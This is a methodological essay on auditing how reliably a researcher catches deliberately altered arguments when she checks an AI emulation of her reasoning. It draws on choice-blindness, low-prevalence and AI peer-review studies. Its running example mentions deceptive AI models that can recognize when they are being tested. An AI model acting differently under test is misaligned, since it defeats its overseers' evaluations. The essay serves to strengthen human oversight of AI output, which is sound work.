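After the review, whoever altered the arguments will show the researcher the changes. She may still defend an altered argument that she accepted, and she may be right, in which case the answer key is wrong. But in choice-blindness experiments people often defended positions they had never held, so a confident defence isn't enough to remove an item. The audit needs a rule for these disputes, written before anyone knows how many there are or whom they would help. A reasonable rule has three parts.

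1. If the checkers now agree that the argument does follow as written, remove the item entirely, from both the number she accepted and the number she reviewed.
2. If her defence depends on a premise that isn't in the item, the item stays and counts as a false acceptance. With version B, for instance, she might say that honest models obviously have no reason to lie. That is the reason the alteration removed.
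3. If she says that a valid argument does represent her view, remove the item if a document from before the review shows that she had changed her mind. Otherwise, reclassify it as unresolved and report the rate with and without it.

The third part is the least satisfactory. She may have changed her mind years ago without writing it down, the item may have persuaded her, or she may be defending a mistake. Her defence will probably sound the same in each case. Suppose she accepts 5 of 12 such arguments and 2 of the 5 are unresolved. Her false acceptance rate is 42% if the unresolved cases are included and 30% (3 of 10) if they are excluded, and readers should see both figures.

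Removing only the altered items she disputes can only lower her false-acceptance rate, because she has no reason to dispute an item she rejected. The checkers should therefore re-examine every altered item without knowing her verdicts. Someone should also ask her about every item that depends on her views, including those she rejected.

### Removing the traces of editing

The researcher might reject an altered argument because one sentence is clumsy or sounds unlike the rest, without noticing anything wrong with the reasoning. That would still count as a correct rejection, so her measured false-acceptance rate would be too low.

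Length is the most obvious trace of an alteration. In one of the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues planted a sweeping generalization by adding more than thirty words to a sentence. The changed sentence in version D is only seven words longer than the original, but that is enough to matter if every altered item is longer too.

An edit also leaves traces when the rest of the text isn't changed to match. Someone who changes "weak evidence" to "no evidence" also has to change any later sentence that mentions the weak evidence. Xi and colleagues let their models edit several passages to plant one error, so that the paper stayed consistent. Automated edits can also damage the text. Nguyen and colleagues found a number with two powers of ten in a row because the edit had replaced only part of it.

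The choice of what to alter can also leave a trace. The language model that Nguyen and colleagues used altered 44% of the equations in the longest quarter and 22% of those in the shortest. A person preparing an audit could easily favor long or elaborate arguments in the same way. It is better to collect suitable arguments first and then choose at random which of them to alter.

Dycke and Gurevych controlled for the effects of editing itself by making harmless changes to other copies of the same papers. They switched sentences between active and passive, changed American spelling to British, introduced small language errors and moved tables. The AI reviewers' reports changed about as much after the harmless edits as after the damaging ones. Without this comparison, someone could have mistaken some of the changes in the reports for a response to the faults.

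In an audit, every item should therefore go through the same rewriting. The preparer makes the alterations first. Then someone who doesn't know which items were altered, or a language model given the same instructions each time, rewrites all the own, emulated and altered items in a common style and to a similar length. The own and emulated items still count as unaltered if the rewriting leaves their premises, inferences, qualifications and conclusions unchanged. A checker has to compare each of them with its source to confirm this. The checker also has to confirm that the planted faults have survived, since a language model may repair a broken inference while rewording it.

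Rewriting removes some of the original's voice, so she may become more reluctant to accept arguments that really are hers. The audit can at least detect this problem as a rise in her false-rejection rate.

To test whether the alterations left any traces, the experimenter can give the valid altered items and the unaltered ones to someone who doesn't know the original's work and ask which have been altered. Nothing is wrong with the reasoning in either group, so this person should do no better than chance if no traces remain. Invalid items are less suitable because an outsider can identify them by finding the fault.

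Rewriting can't stop the original from looking up her own paper. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial at the BMJ, a medical journal, in which the researchers planted errors in three published papers after removing the authors' names and changing the titles and any mention of the study's location. Some reviewers still discovered through literature searches that the papers came from published work. They either assumed that the paper must be good or realized that someone had tampered with it and looked harder for errors. An original will recognize her own published work far more easily, so unpublished notes are a safer source where they exist.

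### Choosing the difficulty

The BMJ trial also shows how much experts can miss. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that 607 reviewers were each sent the same three papers over the course of the trial, with nine major errors planted in each paper. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about two-thirds or more.

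Even among the reviewers who received no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, so the reviewers didn't accept two-thirds of what they should have refused. A reviewer who finds one fatal error can reject a paper without finding the other eight, and some stop looking. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from an earlier BMJ test recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. Each altered item in the audit should therefore contain only one alteration. The researcher's verdict then depends much more on whether she catches it, though she also has only one chance to find a reason to reject the item.

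Missing information may be especially hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial reviewing tools review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration.

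These were AI systems from the first half of 2026, so the result may not hold for people or for newer models. But the difficulty makes sense, because a reader can only notice an omission by thinking of what should have been there. It is also hard to justify counting an omission as an error in the answer key, since every short argument leaves something out. The preparer should use omissions only where the deletion makes the conclusion too broad, or where the missing qualification was repeatedly emphasized in the original.

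The preparer can't rely on guessing how hard each alteration will be to catch. Nguyen and colleagues planted small errors in equations, which a reader could catch from the equation alone, and flaws in experimental reasoning, which required more context. Their best AI system caught 85% of the experimental flaws but only 47% of the equation errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues graded their errors as subtle, clear or blatant. For almost every paper, they made three altered copies that together contained each type of error at each level, plus a clean copy to measure false alarms. Almost every system caught more errors as they became more blatant, and the strongest caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. The levels are comparable only within a type, so a subtle citation error might be much harder to find than a subtle mathematical one.

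The difficulty of the planted errors also partly determines the result. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models caught nearly everything, and writing harder errors took several attempts. Xi and colleagues discarded an error if the model that wrote it judged it too easy or could find it again. After this filter and a check that the edits would fit the text, 39% of one model's errors and 7% of the other's remained. An audit's false-acceptance rate could likewise be low or high depending on which items the preparer kept.

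Before the review, it is best to grade each argument by how hard the alteration is to notice, decide how many of each difficulty to include, and plan to report the results for each level. For invalid arguments, the preparer can tell a few colleagues that each contains a fault and see how many find it in ten minutes. For arguments that express a view the researcher rejects, the preparer can only grade more roughly, based on how openly the argument states that view and how often she has written about it. Neither grade shows whether the emulation's own mistakes are equally hard to notice.

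A sensible spread for 24 altered items would be:

| Alteration | What it tests | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed conclusion | Checking | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken inference | Checking | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Strengthened claim | Checking | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Swapped premise | Recognition | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deleted qualification | Recognition | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rejected commitment | Recognition | 1 | 2 | 2 |

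This gives 12 items for each rate. The six easy ones mainly test whether the researcher is reading at all. If she accepts more than one of them, she probably isn't reading closely enough for her other verdicts to mean much. There are more hard items than easy ones because the people who built the emulation can catch its blatant mistakes themselves and need her to catch the others.

The split should change if most of the emulated work is on subjects she has never written about. The preparer may then be able to document only four or five views well enough to use. It is better to include only those, and admit that the recognition rate is very uncertain, than to fill the remaining places with guesses about what she would reject.

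## Assembling the review and recording the responses

Besides the 24 altered items, the review needs arguments that the researcher should accept, the emulated work it is meant to check, and some arguments by other people. With 96 short arguments, it could contain these sets:

| Set | Items | Useful comparison | What is lost without the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own items | 24 | With altered own items, to see whether she can tell her arguments from damaged versions | A researcher who rejects everything looks perfect |
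| Altered own items | 12 | With altered emulated items, to see whether knowing her own work helps her | Many of the alterations that her past writing can prove wrong |
| Emulated items | 36 | With own items, to see whether she accepts the emulation's work as readily as her own | The work the audit is about |
| Altered emulated items | 12 | With emulated items, to see whether she notices faults planted in the emulation's writing | Any false-acceptance rate for text she has never read |
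| Other people's arguments | 12 | With emulated items on the same questions, to see whether she accepts the emulation's work more often than a colleague's | Any way to tell agreement with the emulation from agreement with sensible arguments in general |

At five minutes per item, the review takes eight hours, so the researcher should do it in several sessions. She should never see both versions of the same argument, because she could find the alteration by comparing them.

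The review needs own items because the false-acceptance rate alone doesn't show how much a researcher's approval is worth. Suppose two researchers each accept 2 of their 24 altered items, a false-acceptance rate of 8%. One accepts 22 of her 24 own items, and the other accepts only 6. The more lenient researcher accepts her own arguments 11 times as often as altered ones, and the stricter researcher only 3 times as often. An approval from the stricter one is therefore weaker evidence, and she would also reject most of the emulation's good work.

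Planting things for people to find can make them strict in this way. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes simulated cancer screening in which the experimenters inserted extra images known to show cancer. Participants found more of the cancers, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, so they were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests of seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

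The researcher in the liability example might have approved a law professor's page on insurance as readily as her emulation's. To test this, the preparer can find good arguments by other people on the questions the emulation answered and rewrite them in the same style as everything else. If the researcher accepts 27 of the 36 emulated items and 9 of the 12 arguments by others, she accepts 75% of each, so her approval isn't evidence that the emulation reasons like her in particular. The arguments by others don't count towards the false-acceptance rate, because she may really agree with them.

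If she accepts many more of the altered emulated items than of the altered items from her own work, say 7 of 12 compared with 2 of 12, her memory or her knowledge of the subject probably helped her with her own work. The acceptance rate for the altered emulated items is then the better guide to new work. But the emulation may have misrepresented her before anyone altered the argument. She could reject an item for that reason without noticing the planted fault, so the review has to record why she rejected it.

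### Source labels

The preparer can label an item as the researcher's own or as her emulation's, or leave it unlabeled. The preparer has to assign these three options at random within each set to measure how much they affect her verdicts. Each option would then apply to 8 own items, 8 altered items, 12 emulated items and 4 arguments by other people. If the altered items had one option more often than the others, she could learn to distrust items presented that way, and nobody could separate the effect of the labeling from the effect of the alterations.

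Suppose she gives these verdicts:

| Label | Own items accepted | Altered items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "Yours" | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| "Your emulation's" | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| All labels | 20 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The bottom row shows the effect of the alterations. She accepts 83% of the own items and 42% of the altered ones. Both groups carried the same mix of labels, so the labels can't explain the difference. Adding up each label's row shows the effect of the labels. She accepts 13 of the 16 items labeled as hers and 7 of the 16 labeled as the emulation's.

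She accepted three more of her own items than altered ones under either label, so the label seems to have made her more lenient without making her worse at telling the items apart. If she had accepted all 8 altered items labeled as hers, that would have meant the label had stopped her from checking at all.

With so few items, a gap of 13 to 7 is only suggestive. If the labels made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time. The comparison also requires false labels, such as "yours" on something the emulation wrote, and the researcher has to agree beforehand that some labels may be false.

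Most audits should therefore use no labels. The preparer can then truthfully tell the researcher that the items come from several sources, and all the items count towards a single rate. But in everyday use she will know that her emulation wrote the page. If the builders think this will change how she reads, they need the crossed design.

### Items the original remembers

The researcher may catch some alterations from memory alone. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) cites earlier work in which people noticed fewer swaps when the experimenters showed them the result days after the choice.

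To find writing that the researcher has largely forgotten, the preparer can send her a long list of her papers and notes about a month before the review, including many that the review won't use, and ask how well she remembers each. The preparer should also leave out of the review any emulated items she saw while helping to build the emulation.

The researcher will still recognize some items, so the response form should ask whether she recognized each one after she has given her verdict. Excluding every item she remembers would be a mistake, because she is most likely to report remembering an altered item when she noticed that it differed from the original. Excluding those items would mostly remove alterations she caught.

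Suppose she rejects 9 of the 12 altered own items and says she remembered the original sentence for 4 of those 9. Her false-acceptance rate is 25% (3 of 12) counting those 4 items and 38% (3 of 8) excluding them. If she had forgotten the papers, she might have caught all, some or none of the 4 by reasoning, so the rate could have been anywhere from 25% to 58% (7 of 12). An audit should report this range, though a wide range mainly shows that the preparer chose papers she knew too well.

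### How many of the items to alter

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and most of the evidence comes from studies of people searching images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* summarizes an early experiment in which volunteers screened artificial baggage. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of images did. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a video surveillance simulation in which participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent.

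Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 newly trained officers. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth block, half of the bags contained one, and the officers received feedback. They spotted threats better in that block and stayed better when threats became rare again, according to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The feedback may have caused some of the improvement, since it came with the extra threats.

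*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say they had found one, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things showed no reliable change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true shift could be smaller.

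If reviewing arguments works the same way, a researcher who rarely meets a bad argument will become less willing to reject anything. Her false-acceptance rate will rise and her false-rejection rate will fall, even though her ability to tell good arguments from bad ones hasn't changed. This is another reason to include own items, since a shift in her willingness to reject and a loss of ability look the same on altered items alone.

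But reviewing arguments may not work the same way. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which they wouldn't in an audit. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people judged whether pictures of skin showed cancer or a harmless mole. With feedback, they missed more cancers when 20% of the pictures showed cancer than when 50% did. Without feedback, according to Caruso and colleagues, people were more willing to call something cancer.

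In some experiments where people sorted things into categories without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline cases they would previously have left out. One of these experiments asked people to pick out unethical research proposals, which is closer to reviewing an argument than searching a suitcase is. A researcher who meets few bad arguments might therefore start rejecting slightly imperfect ones. Nobody seems to have tested this with altered arguments, so it isn't safe to assume that a low share of them would raise her false-acceptance rate, or to correct the rate as if it did.

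#### Precision against realism

The share of altered items seems likely to affect her somehow, so it is hard to make the review both realistic and precise. Suppose the builders expect about one in twenty of the emulation's arguments to be bad and want the review to feel like everyday use. They would alter about 5 of the 96 items. If her true rate of accepting altered arguments is 30%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 20 percentage points (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 5)). With 24 altered items, the typical error falls to about 9 points, but a quarter of the review is altered, and she may read it more suspiciously than she reads her emulation's ordinary work. To have both 24 altered items and a share of one in twenty, she would need to review 480 items, which would take 40 hours.

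Airports face the same dilemma. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that many of them use to insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. They do this partly to measure the screeners and partly to make threats less rare, which should improve detection, so measuring the screeners also changes their performance.

Planting can change what a reviewer looks for as well as how hard she looks. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes. The experimenters then added trials that always contained a target. When all the added targets were the same letter, students found more of that letter in the ordinary trials but no more of the other. In another experiment, where 80% of the added targets were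 one letter, students who received no feedback on the added targets still got better at finding that letter but not the other.

If the preparer mostly reverses conclusions, the researcher may learn to check conclusions, and the test may then measure how well she does that. She could get a low false-acceptance rate without getting better at noticing broken inferences in the emulation's work. Planting several kinds of alteration reduces this risk.

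The dilemma is less serious if the builders use the rate only for verdicts from the same review, because any suspicion the altered items cause applies equally to the emulated items mixed in with them. It is more serious if someone applies the rate to pages the researcher approves during ordinary work, when she expects no planted faults.

The bad arguments she sees also include the emulation's own mistakes. If a third of the 36 emulated items are unfaithful, she should reject 36 of the 96 items, rather than only the 24 planted ones. A review of a poor emulation would realistically contain many bad arguments.

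Builders can vary the share of altered items to test whether it affects the rate of false acceptance. With four sessions of 24 items, they could put 3 altered items in each of the first two sessions and 9 in each of the last two. The sessions with few altered items should come first, because the airport officers' improvement lasted after threats became rare again. Comparing 6 altered items with 18 will reveal only a large difference, which may also arise because the researcher is more tired or more practiced in the later sessions.

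If she uses the emulation every day, planting altered items in her ordinary work is better. At ten items a day with one in twenty altered, she would review 24 altered items in 48 working days without encountering an unusual number of them.

### Noticing a fault without reporting it

A researcher who notices an altered step may not mention it. Most choice-blindness experiments count a swap as missed if the participant says nothing, so they can't distinguish people who didn't notice from people who noticed but kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025, reports two experiments designed to tell these groups apart by measuring participants' pupils, which widen when something surprises them.

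In one experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of color photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had received the higher rating in a competition. After each choice, the computer displayed a photograph for five seconds, and in 16 of the trials they were then asked to explain why they had chosen it. In 8 of those 16, the photograph was the one they had turned down. Nobody had told them that this might happen or invited them to report it.

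Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters explained the trick and gave them a sheet with all the pairs. The participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs and rarely picked one that had not been swapped. They picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass.

Ten people had never objected, and they later identified as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing them. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway. People who had objected to only some of the swaps mostly said they had suspected a wrong key press or a fault in the program.

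The pupil measurements support the same conclusion. Participants' pupils widened more on swapped trials than on unswapped ones, even when they said nothing. The widening did not differ reliably between swaps they reported at the time and swaps they didn't.

The paper goes too far in concluding that choice blindness is mostly a reluctance to speak up, and that this casts doubt on key conclusions of the earlier studies. The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of faces, like the original choice-blindness study. Its 23 participants objected to 60% of the swaps at the time, but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had let pass. Their pupils widened even for swaps they never reported. That could mean they noticed and forgot, or that pupils can react to a mismatch the person isn't aware of. An earlier pupil study by some of the original choice-blindness researchers also found widening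 on unreported swaps, which they attributed to mental effort without awareness.

In the photograph experiment, pupils did not widen reliably for swaps that participants never reported. But this comparison used 16 trials from 11 people, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The sheet of pairs is also an imperfect test of what people noticed earlier. Someone could look at a pair, remember explaining the photograph of the lake, realize they prefer the one of the mountain, and only then work out that the photographs were swapped. The paper acknowledges that this could have influenced the answers.

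It is still strong evidence that people can notice something and stay silent. The experiments used a computer, and participants could more easily blame a computer fault than a person standing in front of them. A researcher reviewing her emulation has other reasons to keep quiet. She may think she has misread the sentence, that the fault is too small to mention, or that the builders will be disappointed.

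It is better to make it easy for the researcher to object than to measure her pupils. Using pupil size alone, the experimenters could tell swapped trials from unswapped ones 66% of the time for photographs and 61% for faces, which is too unreliable for judging a single verdict.

### The response form

The paper recommends that reporting a mismatch take no more work than staying silent. A form that lets the researcher accept an item with one click but makes her write a paragraph to reject it goes against this. Accepting and rejecting should take her about the same amount of work.

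| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1. What is your verdict? | (a) This is my view, and the argument supports it. (b) This is my view, but the argument has a fault. (c) The argument holds up, but this is not my view. (d) This is not my view, and the argument has a fault. (e) I used to think this and no longer do. (f) I can't tell. |
| 2. How likely are you to give the same verdict after another day's thought? | 50% to 100% |
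| 3. Which sentence matters most to your verdict, and why? | Mark one sentence and write one or two of your own |
| 4. Without looking back, what was the argument? | Two or three sentences in your own words |
| 5. Do you remember this passage? | No; I remember the idea; I remember the wording |

Only answer (a) counts as acceptance. Answers (b) and (c) separate checking from recognition, and (c) lets her say "this is not my view" without finding something wrong with the argument. Answer (f) counts as a rejection for every type of item, because nobody should treat it as approval. The audit can treat answer (e) on an own item like a disputed altered item. It can remove the item if an earlier document confirms that she changed her mind, and otherwise report the false-rejection rate with and without it.

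In both pupil experiments, people objected more often when they had been confident in their original choice. A researcher who accepts an item without confidence may therefore have a doubt that she didn't think worth raising. Suppose she accepts 6 of the 24 altered items but is at least 80% confident about only 2 of them. Counting only confident acceptances lowers her false-acceptance rate from 25% to 8%. The builders would have to choose the 80% threshold before the review and also apply it to her own and the emulated items, which may exclude some good work.

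The researcher's restatement shows whether she read what was on the page. If she accepts version B of the argument about deception tests and writes that honest models have no reason to lie, she has restored the original argument without noticing. Some of Wu's participants likewise described the text they had actually chosen.

Writing the restatement may also make her notice the fault, so the form should save her initial verdict and let her change it at the end. The analysis should use her final verdict for both altered and emulated items. If she will approve ordinary work without writing restatements, her initial verdicts better predict how well she will review it.

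A few practice items at the start would also help. In the photograph experiment, only 10 of the 41 participants objected to the first swap, though 31 later identified it, and participants objected more often as the experiment went on. The practice items should include an obviously bad argument, so that the researcher has rejected something before her verdicts count.

### Scoring rejections made for the wrong reason

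Suppose she rejects version B because she thinks it is no longer true that models can often recognize tests. That claim was also in the original, and she hasn't mentioned the broken inference. She would probably have missed the same fault in an argument without that claim.

The false-acceptance rate counts only acceptances, so this rejection doesn't raise it. The audit should report a separate missed-alteration rate, which also counts altered items she rejected without finding the alteration.

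| Response to an altered item | False-acceptance rate | Missed-alteration rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | Counts as accepted | Missed |
| Accepts it, but restates the original version | Counts as accepted | Missed, with a note that she repaired it |
| Rejects it and identifies the changed step or view | Counts as rejected | Found |
| Rejects it for something else, and the objection is mistaken | Counts as rejected | Missed |
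| Rejects it for something else, and the objection is right | Report with and without the item | Report with and without the item |
| Rejects it without a usable reason, or can't tell | Counts as rejected | Unknown |

She doesn't have to use the words in the answer key. If the key lists a conclusion as too broad and she writes that it "only works for some models", she has found the alteration. When an argument is valid but doesn't express her view, she has to object to the view that the preparer changed. It is enough for her to say that version D exaggerates what is lost by waiting, even if she calls this a fault in the argument.

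Suppose she accepts 6 of 24 altered items, finds the alteration in 13, rejects 3 for mistaken reasons and 2 without a usable reason. Her false-acceptance rate is 25%. Her missed-alteration rate is 38% (9 of 24), or 46% (11 of 24) if she also missed the alteration in the 2 unexplained cases. The false-acceptance rate measures how often she accepts bad arguments, so it is the one to use when interpreting her approvals. A much higher missed-alteration rate suggests she is rejecting some bad arguments through luck or general strictness. If she is simply strict, she should also reject many own items.

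If she raises a correct objection that isn't in the key, the argument already had a fault or, for an altered emulated item, the emulation had already misrepresented her. Her rejection is then little evidence that she noticed the planted alteration. But removing such items only when she rejects them would raise her false-acceptance rate, so the table should include both figures.

Two people should score the reasons separately and settle their disagreements afterwards. In the pupil experiments, two raters used participants' spoken explanations to judge whether they had noticed each swap. The raters agreed on 97% of trials with photographs and 91% with faces. Objections to arguments will probably be harder to score, since a vague complaint about the right paragraph may or may not refer to the altered step.

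### The questionnaire at the end

After the last item, but before anyone shows her the answer key, the researcher should answer a few questions about the whole review:

- Did anything about the items seem odd?
- Did you accept any items despite a doubt? Which ones?
- Why didn't you mention the doubt? (I thought I had misread it; it seemed too small; I didn't want to be difficult; I assumed it was part of the test; I didn't care; another reason.)
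- About how many of the items do you think someone had altered?

The researcher should see the full list of items in a new order. Nobody should change a verdict because of her answers. She may be noticing faults now that she missed during the review, and she can't take back an approval that the builders have already acted on. But if she names 4 of the 6 altered items she accepted and hardly any sound ones, she can probably recognize the faults, and the form needs to make them easier to report. If she can't name any, a better form is unlikely to help.

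## What to tell the researcher before and after

How carefully the researcher reads depends partly on whether she expects altered arguments. The builders can say nothing about them, ask her to agree beforehand that some may appear at any time, or tell her to look for them. Each policy gives a false-acceptance rate for a different situation.

| What she hears beforehand | What the rate measures | Where it applies |
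|---|---|---|
| Nothing about altered items | How often she accepts a bad argument when she trusts what she is reading | Everyday use in which she expects no tests |
| Someone may alter some items, at times nobody will announce | How often she accepts one when she knows a test is possible | Verdicts from the same review, and everyday use if the planting continues |
| Some items contain alterations, and her job is to find them | How often she misses one while searching for it | A deliberate last check, such as before publication |

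The researcher's false acceptance rate will probably be lowest when she is deliberately looking for altered arguments. Builders who apply that rate to pages she approves at the end of a working day will probably overestimate how reliable her approval is.

### How much a warning changes

Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) tested whether people catch swapped faces when they are looking for swaps, in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*. Vogel (2024) gives the numbers in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*. In an online experiment, two hundred people chose the more attractive of two faces. They then saw a face presented as their choice and picked the feature that had mattered most. In eight trials it was the face they had turned down, and they could press a button to object. Half of them knew nothing about the swaps and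 missed 58% of them. The other half knew swaps would happen and were instructed to detect them, but still missed 24%.

The instruction cut the misses by more than half, but people who were searching for swaps still missed about a quarter of them. Some of these misses may have happened only because the two faces were hard to tell apart, since people missed more swaps between similar faces. The percentages also don't show whether the instruction made people better at recognizing swaps or just more willing to press the button.

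A vague warning may do much less. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, showed 119 students films of minor crimes and asked them to pick out each perpetrator from six photographs, or say he wasn't there. In a later session, the students had to justify their decisions, some of which the experimenters had changed. One group first read the warning "Keep in mind that procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification procedures!" A second group read it afterwards, a third read a longer explanation afterwards of how the wrong person might end up on trial, and a fourth got no warning. The warnings did not significantly raise the share of changes that students detected, though students warned in advance noticed them sooner.

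This is the closest evidence on asking for general consent, but it isn't very close, because the students heard that mistakes can happen, whereas the researcher would know that someone might alter what she reads on purpose. Nobody seems to have measured how knowing this affects people.

People's expectations can also change even if nobody warns them. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, a 2025 registered report (a study whose plan a journal reviews in advance), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues had 77 students choose between pairs of faces on a computer. The program swapped the chosen face in the 7th, 10th and 14th of 15 trials. After the 8th trial, two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor playing the experimenter fixed it confidently for one group and admitted to the other that he didn't have the skills to deal with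 this kind of error.

| Group | Detected the swap before the fault | First swap after it | Second swap after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter seemed incompetent | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| Experimenter seemed competent | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Control group, no fault | 13% | 13% | 29% |

The 44% was 12 of 27 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. By the next swap, the groups no longer differed reliably, partly because the control group had caught up.

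Two further experiments found the same short-lived effect. In one, with 41 students, the actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. Of the students who heard him criticize it, 25% caught the first swap, and none of the others did. The other experiment, with 442 people online, changed only the welcome message, and again the difference appeared only at the first swap. In both, people with reason to doubt the experimenters also objected slightly more often to faces they had actually chosen (2.9% against 0.4%, and 3.9% against 2.4%). At least part of the effect may therefore be a greater readiness to object.

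A crash in the review software could make the researcher more suspicious for the next item or two. The person running the audit should write down when any fault occurs and which items follow it. They should also not tell the researcher beforehand that the emulation is excellent or unreliable.

### Why trust can hide a mismatch

Vogel et al. and Marchant et al. both propose a Bayesian account of these results, in which people combine their existing beliefs with new evidence. In this account, a swap produces a weak signal that something is wrong. If a person firmly trusts the experiment to show their real choices, that trust outweighs the signal, and they blame their own memory or say nothing.

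Suppose a researcher senses a mismatch in 80% of swapped trials and 10% of unswapped ones. If the researcher expects one swap in 1,000 trials, this feeling raises the probability of a swap to only 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999), or 0.8%. If the researcher expects one in four, it raises the probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.075), or 73%. The researcher has much reason to act on the feeling only in the second case.

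Awkwardness may also keep people from objecting. Marchant and colleagues think the actor mainly made errors seem more likely, but they can't rule out that he made it less awkward to point one out. The second explanation would fit the evidence that people sometimes notice a swap and keep quiet.

The account also helps explain how detection changes during an experiment. Vogel's uninformed participants were less likely to catch the first swap the later it came, perhaps because each accurate trial gave them more reason to trust the next. In Marchant and colleagues' control group, detection rose by the third swap, perhaps because the first two had weakened that trust.

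A researcher could come to trust her emulation in the same way. After fifty good pages, she may blame a doubt about the fifty-first on her own tiredness. But Vogel and colleagues call their model preliminary, and it concerns how people judge whether a picture matches a choice they made seconds ago. A researcher can recheck a step in an argument that bothers her, so her trust in the source may matter less.

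### What an accepted alteration leaves behind

A person who accepts a swap may come to prefer what they were wrongly told they had chosen. In Vogel's experiment, people who had missed a swap became more likely to choose the substituted face when they saw the same pair again. This happened even in the group that knew about the swaps.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), looked for the same effect in political views. They ran the experiment twice, with 140 people and then with 232. Participants marked how far they agreed with 12 statements about Swedish education, health care and the environment on a scale from 0 to 100. A tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had secretly moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read the answers back, and the other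 half also explained them. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

The table gives the share of answers that ended up on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's first rating. Results from the first experiment come before those from the second.

| Answer | Minutes later | A week later |
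|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Unaltered | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

After a week, the accepted answers were still about 10 points from their original position if participants had only read them back, and about 20 points if they had also given reasons. These figures overstate the average effect of an alteration, because people were more likely to accept one when they had initially been less confident. Across all altered answers, including the corrected ones, the shift compared with unaltered answers was 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and about 5 to 7 points after a week.

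The effect of giving reasons is also less certain than the gap between 10 and 20 points suggests. Participants who gave reasons corrected more of the alterations, so those who still accepted one may have been easier to sway anyway. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points a few minutes later, which could be chance. This is a weak argument for dropping the questions about reasons from the audit's response form.

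Rejecting an alteration doesn't always undo its effect. In the second experiment, the longer participants had spent on an altered answer before correcting it, the further they later moved towards it. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that these participants had begun to argue for the altered position before they corrected the answer.

Being open about the alterations may not prevent the change either. Olson, Artenie and colleagues, in *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, had 145 students explain three answers to a questionnaire about avoiding unpleasant experiences. One group explained their real answers, another explained answers that the experimenters had secretly altered, and a third explained similarly altered answers that they knew were hypothetical. A week later, both groups that had explained altered answers had shifted on those questions, with no large difference between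 them. The shift didn't spread to other questions in the questionnaire.

These changes could distort the audit. Suppose the researcher accepts version D of the argument about deception tests, which claims that waiting would do more harm than a deceptive model could, and writes two sentences in its favor. Afterward, she is a little less convinced that the harm from a deceptive model would be irreparable. A month later, the emulation correctly produces an argument based on her old view, and she rejects it. The builders then count a faithful item as unfaithful, and they may retrain the emulation to match a view that their audit gave her.

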